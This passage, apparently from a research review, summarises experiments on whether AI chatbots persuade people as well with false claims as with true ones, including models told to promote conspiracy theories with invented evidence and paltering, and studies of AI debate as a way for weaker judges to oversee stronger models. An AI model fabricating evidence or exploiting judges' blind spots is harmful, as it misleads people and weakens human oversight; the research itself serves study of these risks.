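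The 2026 expert study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, supports the same conclusion. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect between groups, compared with 89 per cent for the total number of claims. If listeners had responded only to accurate claims, leaving out the inaccurate ones should have improved the prediction. The gap between the two figures is uncertain because there were only 13 groups, but it does not support the idea that accuracy is what persuades.

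A much smaller experiment, sometimes taken as evidence that fabrication helps, cannot show that it does. In *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025), 33 people debated GPT-4o-mini and read written arguments. When the model combined invented statistics with personal information, participants moved towards its side 51 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent after reading an argument by a human. These two conditions differed in format and personalization as well as honesty, so any of the three could explain the gap.

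### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) compared AI arguments for true and false conclusions in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 went on to talk with a chatbot, which was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory.

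Everyone started near the middle, so both chatbots had similar listeners and similar room to change their beliefs. The researchers used no control group because earlier experiments of this kind had found almost no change among people who discussed something else. An automated fact-check classified 91 per cent of the theories as false and 2 per cent as true, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

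The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. The instructions allowed the model to invent evidence in the first two experiments and required it to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" in the third. The table shows the average change in belief, in points, and the share of the model's supporting claims that scored below 40 out of 100 in a fact-check.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change when arguing for | Change when arguing against | False claims, for | False claims, against |
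|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, with accuracy instruction | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, the model promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as it debunked them. The small differences could be due to chance, and the confidence intervals rule out an average advantage for debunking of more than about 4 points. One participant's confidence that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 per cent after standard GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence.

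The averages do not show that large shifts were more common among people who heard the case against their theory. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of them moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. Arguing for a theory tended to make many people believe it slightly more, while arguing against it led a smaller number to give it up almost entirely. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but they found the same pattern in the fourth experiment.

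The accuracy instruction reduced the effect of promotion by about two-thirds without clearly weakening debunking. The third experiment used a separate sample, so this comparison is less reliable than one within a single experiment. But debunking worked about equally well in all three experiments, which suggests that their participants were similarly easy to persuade.

Part of the advantage of debunking came from the model's behaviour rather than from listeners preferring the truth. GPT-4o failed to promote the theory in about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was told to. In these conversations it often presented accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points. When the researchers compared only cases in which the model would follow either instruction, the advantage of debunking shrank from 6.4 points to 3.1 and was barely significant.

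Accurate claims can also support a false conclusion. For instance, a chatbot could list real government cover-ups to suggest that the Moon landings were faked. Using true statements to mislead is called paltering. In the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims, where a fact-checker would find few individual claims to correct, belief still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the three experiments.

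The fourth experiment tested four newer models, which were again allowed to invent evidence. The table shows the results when they were told to promote the theory.

| Model | Followed the instruction | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

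When arguing against the theory, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3. Across the three models, neither arguing for the theory nor arguing against it was consistently more effective. A far smaller share of Claude's claims were false than of Grok's or Gemini's, and Claude was at least as good at promoting the theory. This fits the British finding that false claims don't add persuasion, but the models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

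GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was supposed to promote, so the large advantage for truth with this model came from its developer's training rather than from the listeners. Someone who wanted to spread a conspiracy theory could have used one of the other three models.

### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

People might be easier to mislead about theories they already half believe than about ordinary facts. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid people to correctly answer ten two-choice questions covering trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some participants worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned a bonus for succeeding. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

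| Quiz-takers | Correct answers | Difference from working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% | |
| Claude arguing for the right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 pp |
| Human arguing for the right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 pp |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 pp |
| Human arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 pp |

Claude's false arguments shifted slightly more answers than its true ones, compared with the answers of people who worked alone. People chose the right answer 82 per cent of the time when Claude argued for it and the wrong answer 45 per cent of the time when Claude argued for that. The first figure is higher because most people would have answered correctly without help.

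That comparison is unfair to truth, because there were fewer wrong answers to correct than right answers to spoil. Dividing each change by the share of answers that could have changed in that direction gives a different picture:

*wrong answers corrected: 12.2 ÷ 29.8 ≈ 41%*

*right answers spoiled: 15.1 ÷ 70.2 ≈ 22%*

For human persuaders, the corresponding figures are about 26 and 11 per cent. On this measure, both kinds of persuader did roughly twice as well when arguing for the truth. (These are net figures, since a few people may have moved away from the persuader's position.) A second experiment, with DeepSeek v3, gave a similar result. Accuracy started at 75.3 per cent, and the model raised it by 8.3 percentage points with true arguments and lowered it by 17.5 with false ones.

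The higher rate of correction doesn't prove that true arguments are more convincing in themselves. People who get a quiz question wrong are often guessing, which gives them little reason to resist advice. A fair test would compare people who are equally sure of their answers.

### The listener's own knowledge

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that allow this comparison. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer.

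In the last discussion of each of the first two experiments, the adviser always disagreed with participants about a question on which they were very unsure. Arguments for the right answer were no more persuasive than arguments for the wrong one. In the first experiment, GPT-4.5 persuaded participants 76 per cent of the time when it argued for the right answer and 82 per cent when it argued for the wrong one, a difference that could be due to chance.

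In the fourth experiment, participants were about 90 per cent confident at the start of the last discussion. Human advisers succeeded 65 per cent of the time with right answers and 33 per cent with wrong ones. GPT-5 succeeded 78 per cent of the time with right answers and 63 per cent with wrong ones, a gap that narrowly missed significance. The researchers suggest that being right may help AI less than it helps humans, but this difference was also not significant.

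The human advisers did worst when they had to defend a wrong answer that they had earlier rejected, succeeding 26 per cent of the time. Even when arguing for a right answer, they made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations, compared with 5 per cent for GPT-5. One adviser, for example, told a partner that helium makes a balloon defy gravity.

Jones and colleagues then combined 677 disagreements between participants and AI from all four experiments. They used only discussions in which the adviser's earlier record could not explain any advantage of true claims over false ones. The table gives the estimated chance that the AI persuaded the participant. Confidence is on a scale where 0 means a pure guess.

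| Participant's confidence | AI argues for the right answer | AI argues for the wrong answer | Advantage of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1 point |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 17 points |

Confident people resisted persuasion mainly when they were right. Those who were confidently wrong were persuaded almost as often as those who were less sure. This suggests that resistance came from knowledge of the question rather than stubbornness, since stubborn people would have resisted whether they were right or wrong. The analysis was exploratory, but it explains why true claims could be no more persuasive on average than false ones among Costello and colleagues' participants, who were all unsure.

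A person's confidence about a contested proposition may come from their values and be a poor guide to how much they know. A parent who firmly opposes school uniforms may have no idea what uniforms cost. If knowledge is what protects people from false claims, that parent's conviction would do little to help them spot a false price.

Another part of truth's advantage came from the AI conceding. Across the four experiments, models abandoned their assigned answer in 8 per cent of conversations when it was wrong, but in only one of 1,467 when it was right. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day for ten days reaches half its final size. The correct answer is day 9, and a model told to argue for day 5 conceded more than half the time. Some false answers are hard to defend because the listener can work through the steps. Leaving out the conversations in which the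 model conceded did not remove the link between confidence and truth's advantage.

The form of the advice mattered too. In the third experiment, some participants got only a one-line hint naming an answer. Among those who got no feedback, right hints succeeded no more often than wrong ones in the first four discussions (25 and 32 per cent). In full conversations, the AI succeeded 81 per cent of the time with right answers and 48 per cent with wrong ones. Explaining the right answers therefore seems to have helped, as they were not simply more plausible at first glance. That is encouraging for debate, which relies on arguments to separate true answers from false ones.

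### Whether listeners notice

In the expert study, persuadees rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". This rating had a correlation of 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, so inaccuracy accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in the ratings. Persuadees' feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

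Costello and colleagues found something similar for false conclusions. In their first experiment, people rated the strength of the conspiracy-promoting chatbot's arguments at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the debunking chatbot. They also thought the promoting chatbot gave them more new information, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. The second experiment had similar ratings, but the paper's pooled analysis of all four experiments favours the debunking chatbot, so it is unclear which kind of chatbot people generally prefer. None of the ratings suggests that the false claims put people off much.

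Listeners can learn to distrust an adviser if someone shows them the right answers. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, the AI was either right in all of the first four discussions or wrong in all of them. In the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that participants held with an average confidence of 95 per cent. The table shows how often it still persuaded them.

| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
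|---|---|---|
| Participant saw the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Participant did not see them | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not detectably reduce the AI's influence. The difference between 38 and 48 per cent could be due to chance. Even with feedback, people could not tell why the AI had been wrong. In the first experiment, those whose AI adviser had been consistently wrong thought it about equally likely that it had made mistakes and that it had been instructed to mislead them.

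In the quiz experiment, people seem to have caught errors on their own. Claude's success at steering people to wrong answers fell by 1.6 percentage points with each question, or about 14 points over the quiz, while its success with right answers did not clearly fall. After participants stayed at least 80 per cent confident of a right answer despite Claude's arguments against it, they followed its later advice 60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6. There was no such drop for human persuaders. Liu and colleagues conclude that participants learned to discount the AI.

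The two results are compatible. People working alone got 70 per cent of the quiz questions right but only about half of Jones and colleagues' questions, so the quiz-takers could check more of what they heard against their own knowledge. People can do less of this checking in political conversations. They may recognise a false statistic about immigration, but nobody can show them the correct answer to whether immigration should fall.

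### What people share, and what a correction undoes

True claims had a clearer advantage in what people were willing to say publicly. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants, before and after the conversation, to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one opposing it rose by 22.2.

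Promotion had much less effect. The share of people who would publish a supporting post rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, and none of these increases was statistically significant. In the conversations where the models followed their instructions, debunking had about three times as much effect as promotion on what people would post.

Costello and colleagues suspect that people are more careful in public because sharing a falsehood could damage their reputation. Nobody published anything, so the experiment shows only what people said they would do. The same caution may not apply to contested propositions. Someone newly persuaded to support school uniforms might start an argument by posting about it, but is unlikely to look foolish.

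False beliefs were also easy to reverse. After the conversations promoting a theory, participants read a warning that the AI might have used false information. They then talked to a new copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. The participant who had become 99 per cent sure about aircraft trails ended at 10 per cent. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against their theory also had a corrective conversation, and their belief stayed low.

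Most of the harm disappeared once a second AI pointed out the false claims. This gives some support to the premise behind debate, that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. In the other conversations in these experiments, the persuader faced no opponent, so any objection had to come from the listener. But the correction had advantages that a debater would lack. The researchers had already warned participants about the first AI, and the second AI could read the first one's secret instructions. The second AI also had the last word, whereas in a debate the side that made the false claims could defend them.

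## Debates about a hidden text, where answers can be checked

In a judged debate, unlike in those corrective conversations, both sides can answer each other. Many experiments with known answers use a reading-comprehension task in which two debaters who have read a short story argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge, who has not read the story, picks an answer.

### The task

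The questions come from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, many of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Experimenters pair the correct answer with a wrong answer that readers found tempting. One question is about the main concern of an alien ship that has trapped a group of humans. The correct answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. A debater defending the wrong answer can quote the ship's remark that its masters "will be displeased" if the humans arrive damaged, and add that bounty hunters would also want them unharmed. A judge who hasn't read the story can't confirm that it never mentions bounty hunters.

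Hiding the story forces the judge to rely on the debaters. The experimenters still have a trustworthy answer key, because other people have read the whole story and answered the questions. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues used only questions that every reader with unlimited time answered correctly but fewer than half of those given 45 seconds got right.

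### From no benefit to a ten-point lead

The first tests found that arguments did not help. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid 14 freelance writers to argue for right or wrong answers and to support each argument with up to three short extracts from the story. Then 194 crowd workers had 90 seconds to look through the story and choose between the answers. In some rounds they also saw the extracts, or the extracts and the arguments. The extracts made them more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further.

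The writers had worked independently, so neither side had answered the other. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to rebut the existing arguments. The 16 judges had five minutes for each decision. They chose the right answer 74.8 per cent of the time with the story and extracts, 72.8 per cent when they also had the opening arguments, and 72.2 per cent after reading the rebuttals. These differences could be due to chance.

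In both experiments the story was only partly hidden, because judges could search it themselves. The time they spent on the arguments left them less time to read the story. The results therefore provide little evidence about judges who depend entirely on the debaters.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues hid the story completely. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew it was genuine. After each round the judge stated how likely each answer was and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was:

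*score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds*

A judge who stops at once and calls the answers equally likely scores −1. One who is 80 per cent sure of an answer after two extra rounds scores about −0.42 if right and −2.42 if wrong, so the scoring heavily penalises overconfidence.

Judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies, a difference that was only just significant (P = 0.04). Debates were also about a third shorter and revealed an average of 3.5 per cent of the story. The average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so on this measure judges who questioned a consultant did worse than they would have by guessing. The two sets of results are not perfectly comparable, because the researchers began the debates in February 2023 but developed the consultancies only in June, and the participants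 changed somewhat in between.

When GPT-4 replaced the human speakers, judges were no longer more accurate with debate (78 per cent) than with consultancy (80 per cent). GPT-4 was poor at defending wrong answers. When it did so as a consultant, judges still chose correctly 87 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for human consultants. It was also a weak debater, and 35 per cent of the material it quoted in debates had already appeared, compared with 3 per cent for humans.

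Khan and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, and put more effort into making it persuasive. Each debater made three arguments of up to 150 words. Consultants had 300 words per turn, so that judges read about the same amount in both formats. In the main test, 21 people gave 953 verdicts. The table compares the results with those of Michael and colleagues.

| Speakers | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Question only |
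|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (Michael and colleagues) | Humans | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | Humans | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Humans | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Language model | 76% | 54% | 48% |

The two studies used different questions and judges, so the table doesn't show that GPT-4-Turbo debates better than students do. Within the second study, though, debate had a clear advantage for both kinds of judge. Human judges' confidence was also a fair guide to their accuracy. When they only read the transcript of a debate, the verdicts they gave with at least 75 per cent confidence were right 94 per cent of the time. Judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters.

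### Accuracy as a win rate

When one debater defends the right answer and the other the wrong one, the judge is correct exactly when the first debater wins. Calling that debater "honest" and the other "dishonest" gives an identity:

*judge accuracy = honest debater's win rate*

A simple model of skill, similar to the one behind chess ratings, links this win rate to persuasiveness. If h is the persuasive strength of the honest debater and d that of the dishonest one, then:

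*accuracy = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(h − d)))*

Here exp means e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. Khan and colleagues use the same formula with Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. One unit of h or d equals about 174 Elo points.

Only the gap between the two strengths affects accuracy. The table shows a pair of weak debaters, then three ways of improving them.

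| Debaters | h | d | h − d | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak pair | 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| Both gain 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| Honest gains 2, dishonest gains 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| Honest gains 1, dishonest gains 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 50% |

If both debaters become more persuasive by the same amount, the judge's accuracy does not change. It rises only if the improvement helps the honest debater more. In most experiments the two debaters are copies of one model, so their general skill cancels out and any difference in persuasiveness comes from having the right answer. The premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie means that the honest debater has an advantage. Using debate to supervise increasingly capable systems also requires that this advantage not shrink as the debaters improve.

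The gap reflects how persuasive the truth is, as well as any reluctance the model has to argue for a falsehood and any hints in the wording of the answers. It also averages over questions that the honest debater is almost certain to win and questions with little evidence.

Consultancy follows a different formula, because the judge hears only one side and the consultant is wrong half the time:

*accuracy = ½ × (honest consultant's win rate + 1 − dishonest consultant's win rate)*

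Suppose a consultant convinces the judge 80 per cent of the time when right and 40 per cent when wrong. Accuracy is then 70 per cent. Adding 1.5 units of strength in both roles, which would be harmless in debate, raises the two win rates to about 95 and 75 per cent and lowers accuracy to 60 per cent. A consultant who always convinced the judge would reduce accuracy to 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

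### Why more persuasive debaters helped

Khan and colleagues used a method called best-of-N sampling to make their debaters more persuasive without using the answer key. At each turn, the debater wrote up to 16 or 32 versions of its argument. A second model, which could not see the story, read each version beside a stock reply, "My answer is the best choice and my opponent is wrong." The software kept the version that made this second model most likely to choose the debater's answer. Both debaters got the same help, so the procedure did not favour the correct answer.

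The researchers also had some debaters revise their arguments after criticism, which worked less well. They ranked 20 debaters in a tournament, then had each one debate a copy of itself on a separate set of 400 questions. The higher a debater ranked, the more accurate the judge was. In the formula, h rose more than d. In consultancy, the same methods helped consultants more when they were wrong, and accuracy fell.

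The most likely reason for the difference is that the story contains better evidence for the honest debater. One of an honest debater's 16 attempts may contain the passage that settles the question, while a dishonest debater can only look for a passage that is easy to misread. In a consultancy, no opponent answers a well-chosen misleading quotation. Consistent with this explanation, stronger debaters used more and longer quotations from the story, while weaker ones more often made quotations up.

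Debaters gained nothing by inventing quotations, because software compared each quotation with the story, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and marked it as verified or unverified. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations. At first, the model acting as judge gave unverified quotations just as much weight, and the marks helped only after the researchers rewrote the instructions. Among the human judges who answered a survey, 81 per cent said they relied mostly on quotations.

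The researchers also tested quotations and arguments separately, with a language model as judge. Accuracy was lowest when debaters could argue but not quote, and highest when they could quote but not argue. Letting debaters add their own arguments to the quotations helped the dishonest debater more than the honest one. This agrees with the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, in which extracts from the story helped people and arguments did not. Much of debate's success in this task therefore seems to come from the evidence that the two opponents choose, and little of it from their eloquence.

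Verifying a quotation proves that the words are in the story, but not that they mean what the debater says they mean. The honest debater also has to find the right passage, and used the evidence poorly in 67 per cent of the debates that human judges got wrong. Khan and colleagues warn that without any checking, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was correct.

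Choosing the best of a few arguments also puts less pressure on a model than training it to win. Even so, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that with trained debaters, judges got 65.7 per cent of the hard questions right in debate, compared with 56.7 per cent in ordinary consultancy.

### When nothing is hidden

Hiding the story handicaps the judge artificially, whereas someone supervising a more capable AI may be able to see all the evidence and still not understand it. Before settling on the reading task, Khan and colleagues tried debates in which the judge could see everything. GPT-4 did worse on nine of ten sets of questions when it judged debates between copies of itself than when it worked alone. Claude 2, a weaker model, did not benefit from judging GPT-4's debates.

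Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared the two situations on a larger scale. They used 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, everyone saw the same material. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones.

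Debate beat consultancy in both situations, but consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time. A harder test is whether debate beats a judge who answers without any help. With a hidden text, it did for every judge except the weakest, though all four did better still when they could simply read the text. On the five text-only tasks with nothing hidden, the benefit mostly disappeared:

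- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with debate than alone.
- GPT-3.5 did slightly better with debate (P = 0.037).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, did worse with debate.

On the hidden-text tasks, more persuasive debaters still led to more accurate verdicts, but the effect was smaller than Khan and colleagues had found. On the tasks with nothing hidden, accuracy hardly changed. Every debater did better arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one, so h exceeded d throughout. But the gap did not clearly widen as the debaters became more persuasive, so the formula predicts little change in accuracy.

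One reason is that refuting a lie doesn't help if the judge can't follow the refutation. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which the strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer, and found that the judge had made a logical error in 11 of them. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge did not use it. In debates about a story, by contrast, a false quotation is marked as false, which any judge can understand.

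Kenton and colleagues did find one advantage of debate that matters for supervision. They looked only at cases where the speaker was defending the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges who heard a consultant mostly accepted that answer, whether it was right or wrong. In debates, judges were much better at noticing when the answer was wrong, though they were also slightly more likely to reject it when it was right.

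### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, narrows down when debate works if the judge can see the whole problem. Elasky and colleagues had a strong model solve a programming problem or a visual puzzle from a test called ARC-AGI-2. A copy of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The consultancy version had no critic, and no model had to defend an answer it had not chosen.

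The researchers scored verdicts with macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The table shows how many points higher judges scored with debate than with consultancy. The last column shows the share of correct debate verdicts in which the judge had checked the solution itself.

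| Debater and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 53% |

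With simpler instructions, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points but remained significant. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge alone at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good, so the judge had nothing to gain from the critic's opinion. The critic also seems to have made those judges less careful. The gpt-oss judge checked 82 per cent of the time in consultancies, but in debates it mostly took the critic's opinion as testimony and summarised it.

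Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic classifies solutions better than the judge and the judge verifies what the critic says. They present this as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs. Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either condition would be enough alone. The hypothesis helps explain the earlier results, because a debater who has read a story is bound to know the answer better than a judge who hasn't, and a system that verifies quotations does much of the judge's checking.

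Back-and-forth argument added little. In the successful pairs, the judge did as well after the critic's first statement as after a full debate. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three, and Khan and colleagues' model judges did best after one or two. Human judges may need more rounds. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, a quarter of the debates between humans that judges got wrong had ended after a single round, before either side could expose the other's errors.

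### What a political proposition lacks

In the story debates, both sides accept one short text as the only evidence, and software can check what it contains. Debaters arguing about school uniforms can draw on many studies and dispute which to trust. A checker could still confirm that a figure appears in a government report, which would penalise false claims of the kind that persuaded people as much as true ones in the British study. But quotations cannot establish that saving parents money matters more than letting children choose their clothes.

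The judges of the story debates also had no prior opinion about the answers. In 91 per cent of the debates run by Michael and colleagues, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45 and 55 per cent. Few people are that undecided about immigration, and the researchers warn that debate may work differently on political and ethical issues. Other experiments have tested debates about factual claims with judges who had prior beliefs.

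The formula for accuracy requires an answer key to identify which debater is h and which is d. Without one, the formula still predicts who will win but no longer measures accuracy. If the side in favour of uniforms starts winning more often as both debaters improve, its case may be stronger or just easier to make persuasive.

The condition proposed by Elasky and colleagues fails in a similar way. An AI may know far more than the judge about the effects of uniforms, and debate could help pass that knowledge on. But where the answer depends on what the judge cares about, the judge has information that the debaters lack. Michael and colleagues make a related point about ambiguous questions, whose right answer depends on the asker's situation and values. They suggest that debaters may need to ask about these before committing to an answer, and warn that a debater could instead persuade the judge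 to frame the question in a way that works against the judge's own interests. Debaters can exploit ambiguity even when a question has an answer key. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 errors on a test of common misconceptions and found that in six of them the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had won by choosing the reading that suited its answer.

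## Debates on disputed factual claims, where judges hold prior beliefs

On some scientific questions, many people already hold a view that experts reject, whereas nobody has an opinion about the details of a fictional story before reading it. Two studies have tested whether a debate corrects such people when they act as judges. One used claims about COVID-19, and the other used scientific developments that few people know much about.

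### Mainstream and sceptical judges

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 Americans about the origin of COVID-19 and about vaccines and masks, then chose 68 of them as judges. Half of the judges held mainstream scientific views, and the rest were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work.

The judges assessed claims from a set of 121, such as "Pregnant women with coronavirus are at an increased risk of severe illness." Experts had labelled each claim true or false by checking it against journal articles. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite verdicts. In a consultancy, one copy argued for a verdict chosen at random. Both formats had three rounds, and judges could ask questions. The AI could cite web pages that the researchers had collected, including misinformation that supported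 the incorrect verdict, but the judges could not read those pages.

Judges gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after each session. The table shows how often they were right, based on 448 sessions in each format.

| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
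| **All** | **63.2% → 70.1%** | **61.4% → 60.0%** |

Final accuracy was 10 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy. The paper's summary reports improvements of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, which are also measured against consultancy. Compared with their own first verdicts, both groups gained about 7 points from debate. The reported improvements differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate. The 4.7-point gap for sceptics could be due to chance.

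Mainstream judges did badly in consultancies because they gave up correct answers too easily. When the judge was right and the consultant argued for the false answer, mainstream judges switched 61 per cent of the time and sceptics 39 per cent. When the judge was wrong and the consultant was right, the two groups switched about equally often (78 and 72 per cent). Perhaps people who distrust official advice also distrust an AI adviser, but the experiment did not test this.

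An opponent protected mainstream judges from much of this harm. They went from a right verdict to a wrong one in 22.9 per cent of consultancies but only 8.6 per cent of debates. Debate also made confidence a better guide to accuracy, which Rahman and colleagues measured with the Brier score:

*Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²*

The score is the squared difference between a judge's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A judge who always reports 50 per cent confidence scores 0.25. Debate improved the judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231. Consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, so judges would have done better by reporting 50 per cent every time.

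The comparison between the formats is weakened because the researchers did not assign judges to them at random. All 68 judges did consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges were only slightly more accurate before the debates than the full group had been before the consultancies, so they did not know much more about the claims. But they were probably better at weighing arguments, and they had already practised. Part of the 10-point gap may come from this selection.

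It is also unclear how much prior beliefs affected judges' accuracy in this experiment. Before any arguments, sceptics were only 2 to 4 points less accurate than mainstream judges. Many of the claims, such as whether talking spreads droplets, were ones that someone who distrusts vaccines has no particular reason to get wrong. The results show that debate can help people with unorthodox views, but they are weaker evidence that it can overturn the false beliefs that cause errors.

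### Models given human profiles

Rahman and colleagues also used language models as judges. For some debates, they gave GPT-4o the profile of one of the human judges, with that person's age, education, politics and answers to questions about COVID-19.

| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a profile that the debaters could see | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o with a profile that the debaters could not see | 77.3% |
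| Qwen2.5-7B without a profile | 70.7% |
| Humans | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a profile | 69.8% |

Letting the debaters see the judge's profile made little difference. Personalization also has weak effects in persuasion experiments, and in a debate both sides can adapt their arguments to the judge, so any benefit should partly cancel out.

The more surprising result is that models imitating people were more accurate than the people. The researchers take this as a sign that such judges could help to supervise advanced AI. But the profiles don't seem to have made GPT-4o judge debates more like the people it was imitating. Without a profile, it gave the same verdict as the human judge in 67.9 per cent of debates, and with one, in 66.1 per cent. Even two judges whose errors had nothing to do with each other would often agree, simply because both are usually right:

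*0.701 × 0.785 + 0.299 × 0.215 ≈ 0.61*

The profiled model therefore agreed with its human counterpart only about 5 percentage points more often than an unrelated judge of the same accuracy. The profiles improved accuracy for some other reason, which the study does not identify, so the result is weak evidence of how real people with those beliefs would judge.

In the June 2025 version of the paper, people judged only the COVID-19 claims, while models also judged 184 claims about climate change. Consultants arguing for the wrong verdict sharply reduced the models' accuracy on both subjects, and debate gave steadier results. The climate figures should be interpreted with caution because about 80 per cent of those claims were true, so a judge that always answered "true" would have scored about 80 per cent.

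### Beliefs that lead to the wrong answer

Carro and colleagues designed their 2026 experiments so that a false belief would produce wrong answers. They chose ten developments in science and technology, including supersonic aircraft, exascale supercomputers and mirror-image versions of biological molecules. For each, they wrote a true and a false general statement, then ten pairs of specific statements that followed from them.

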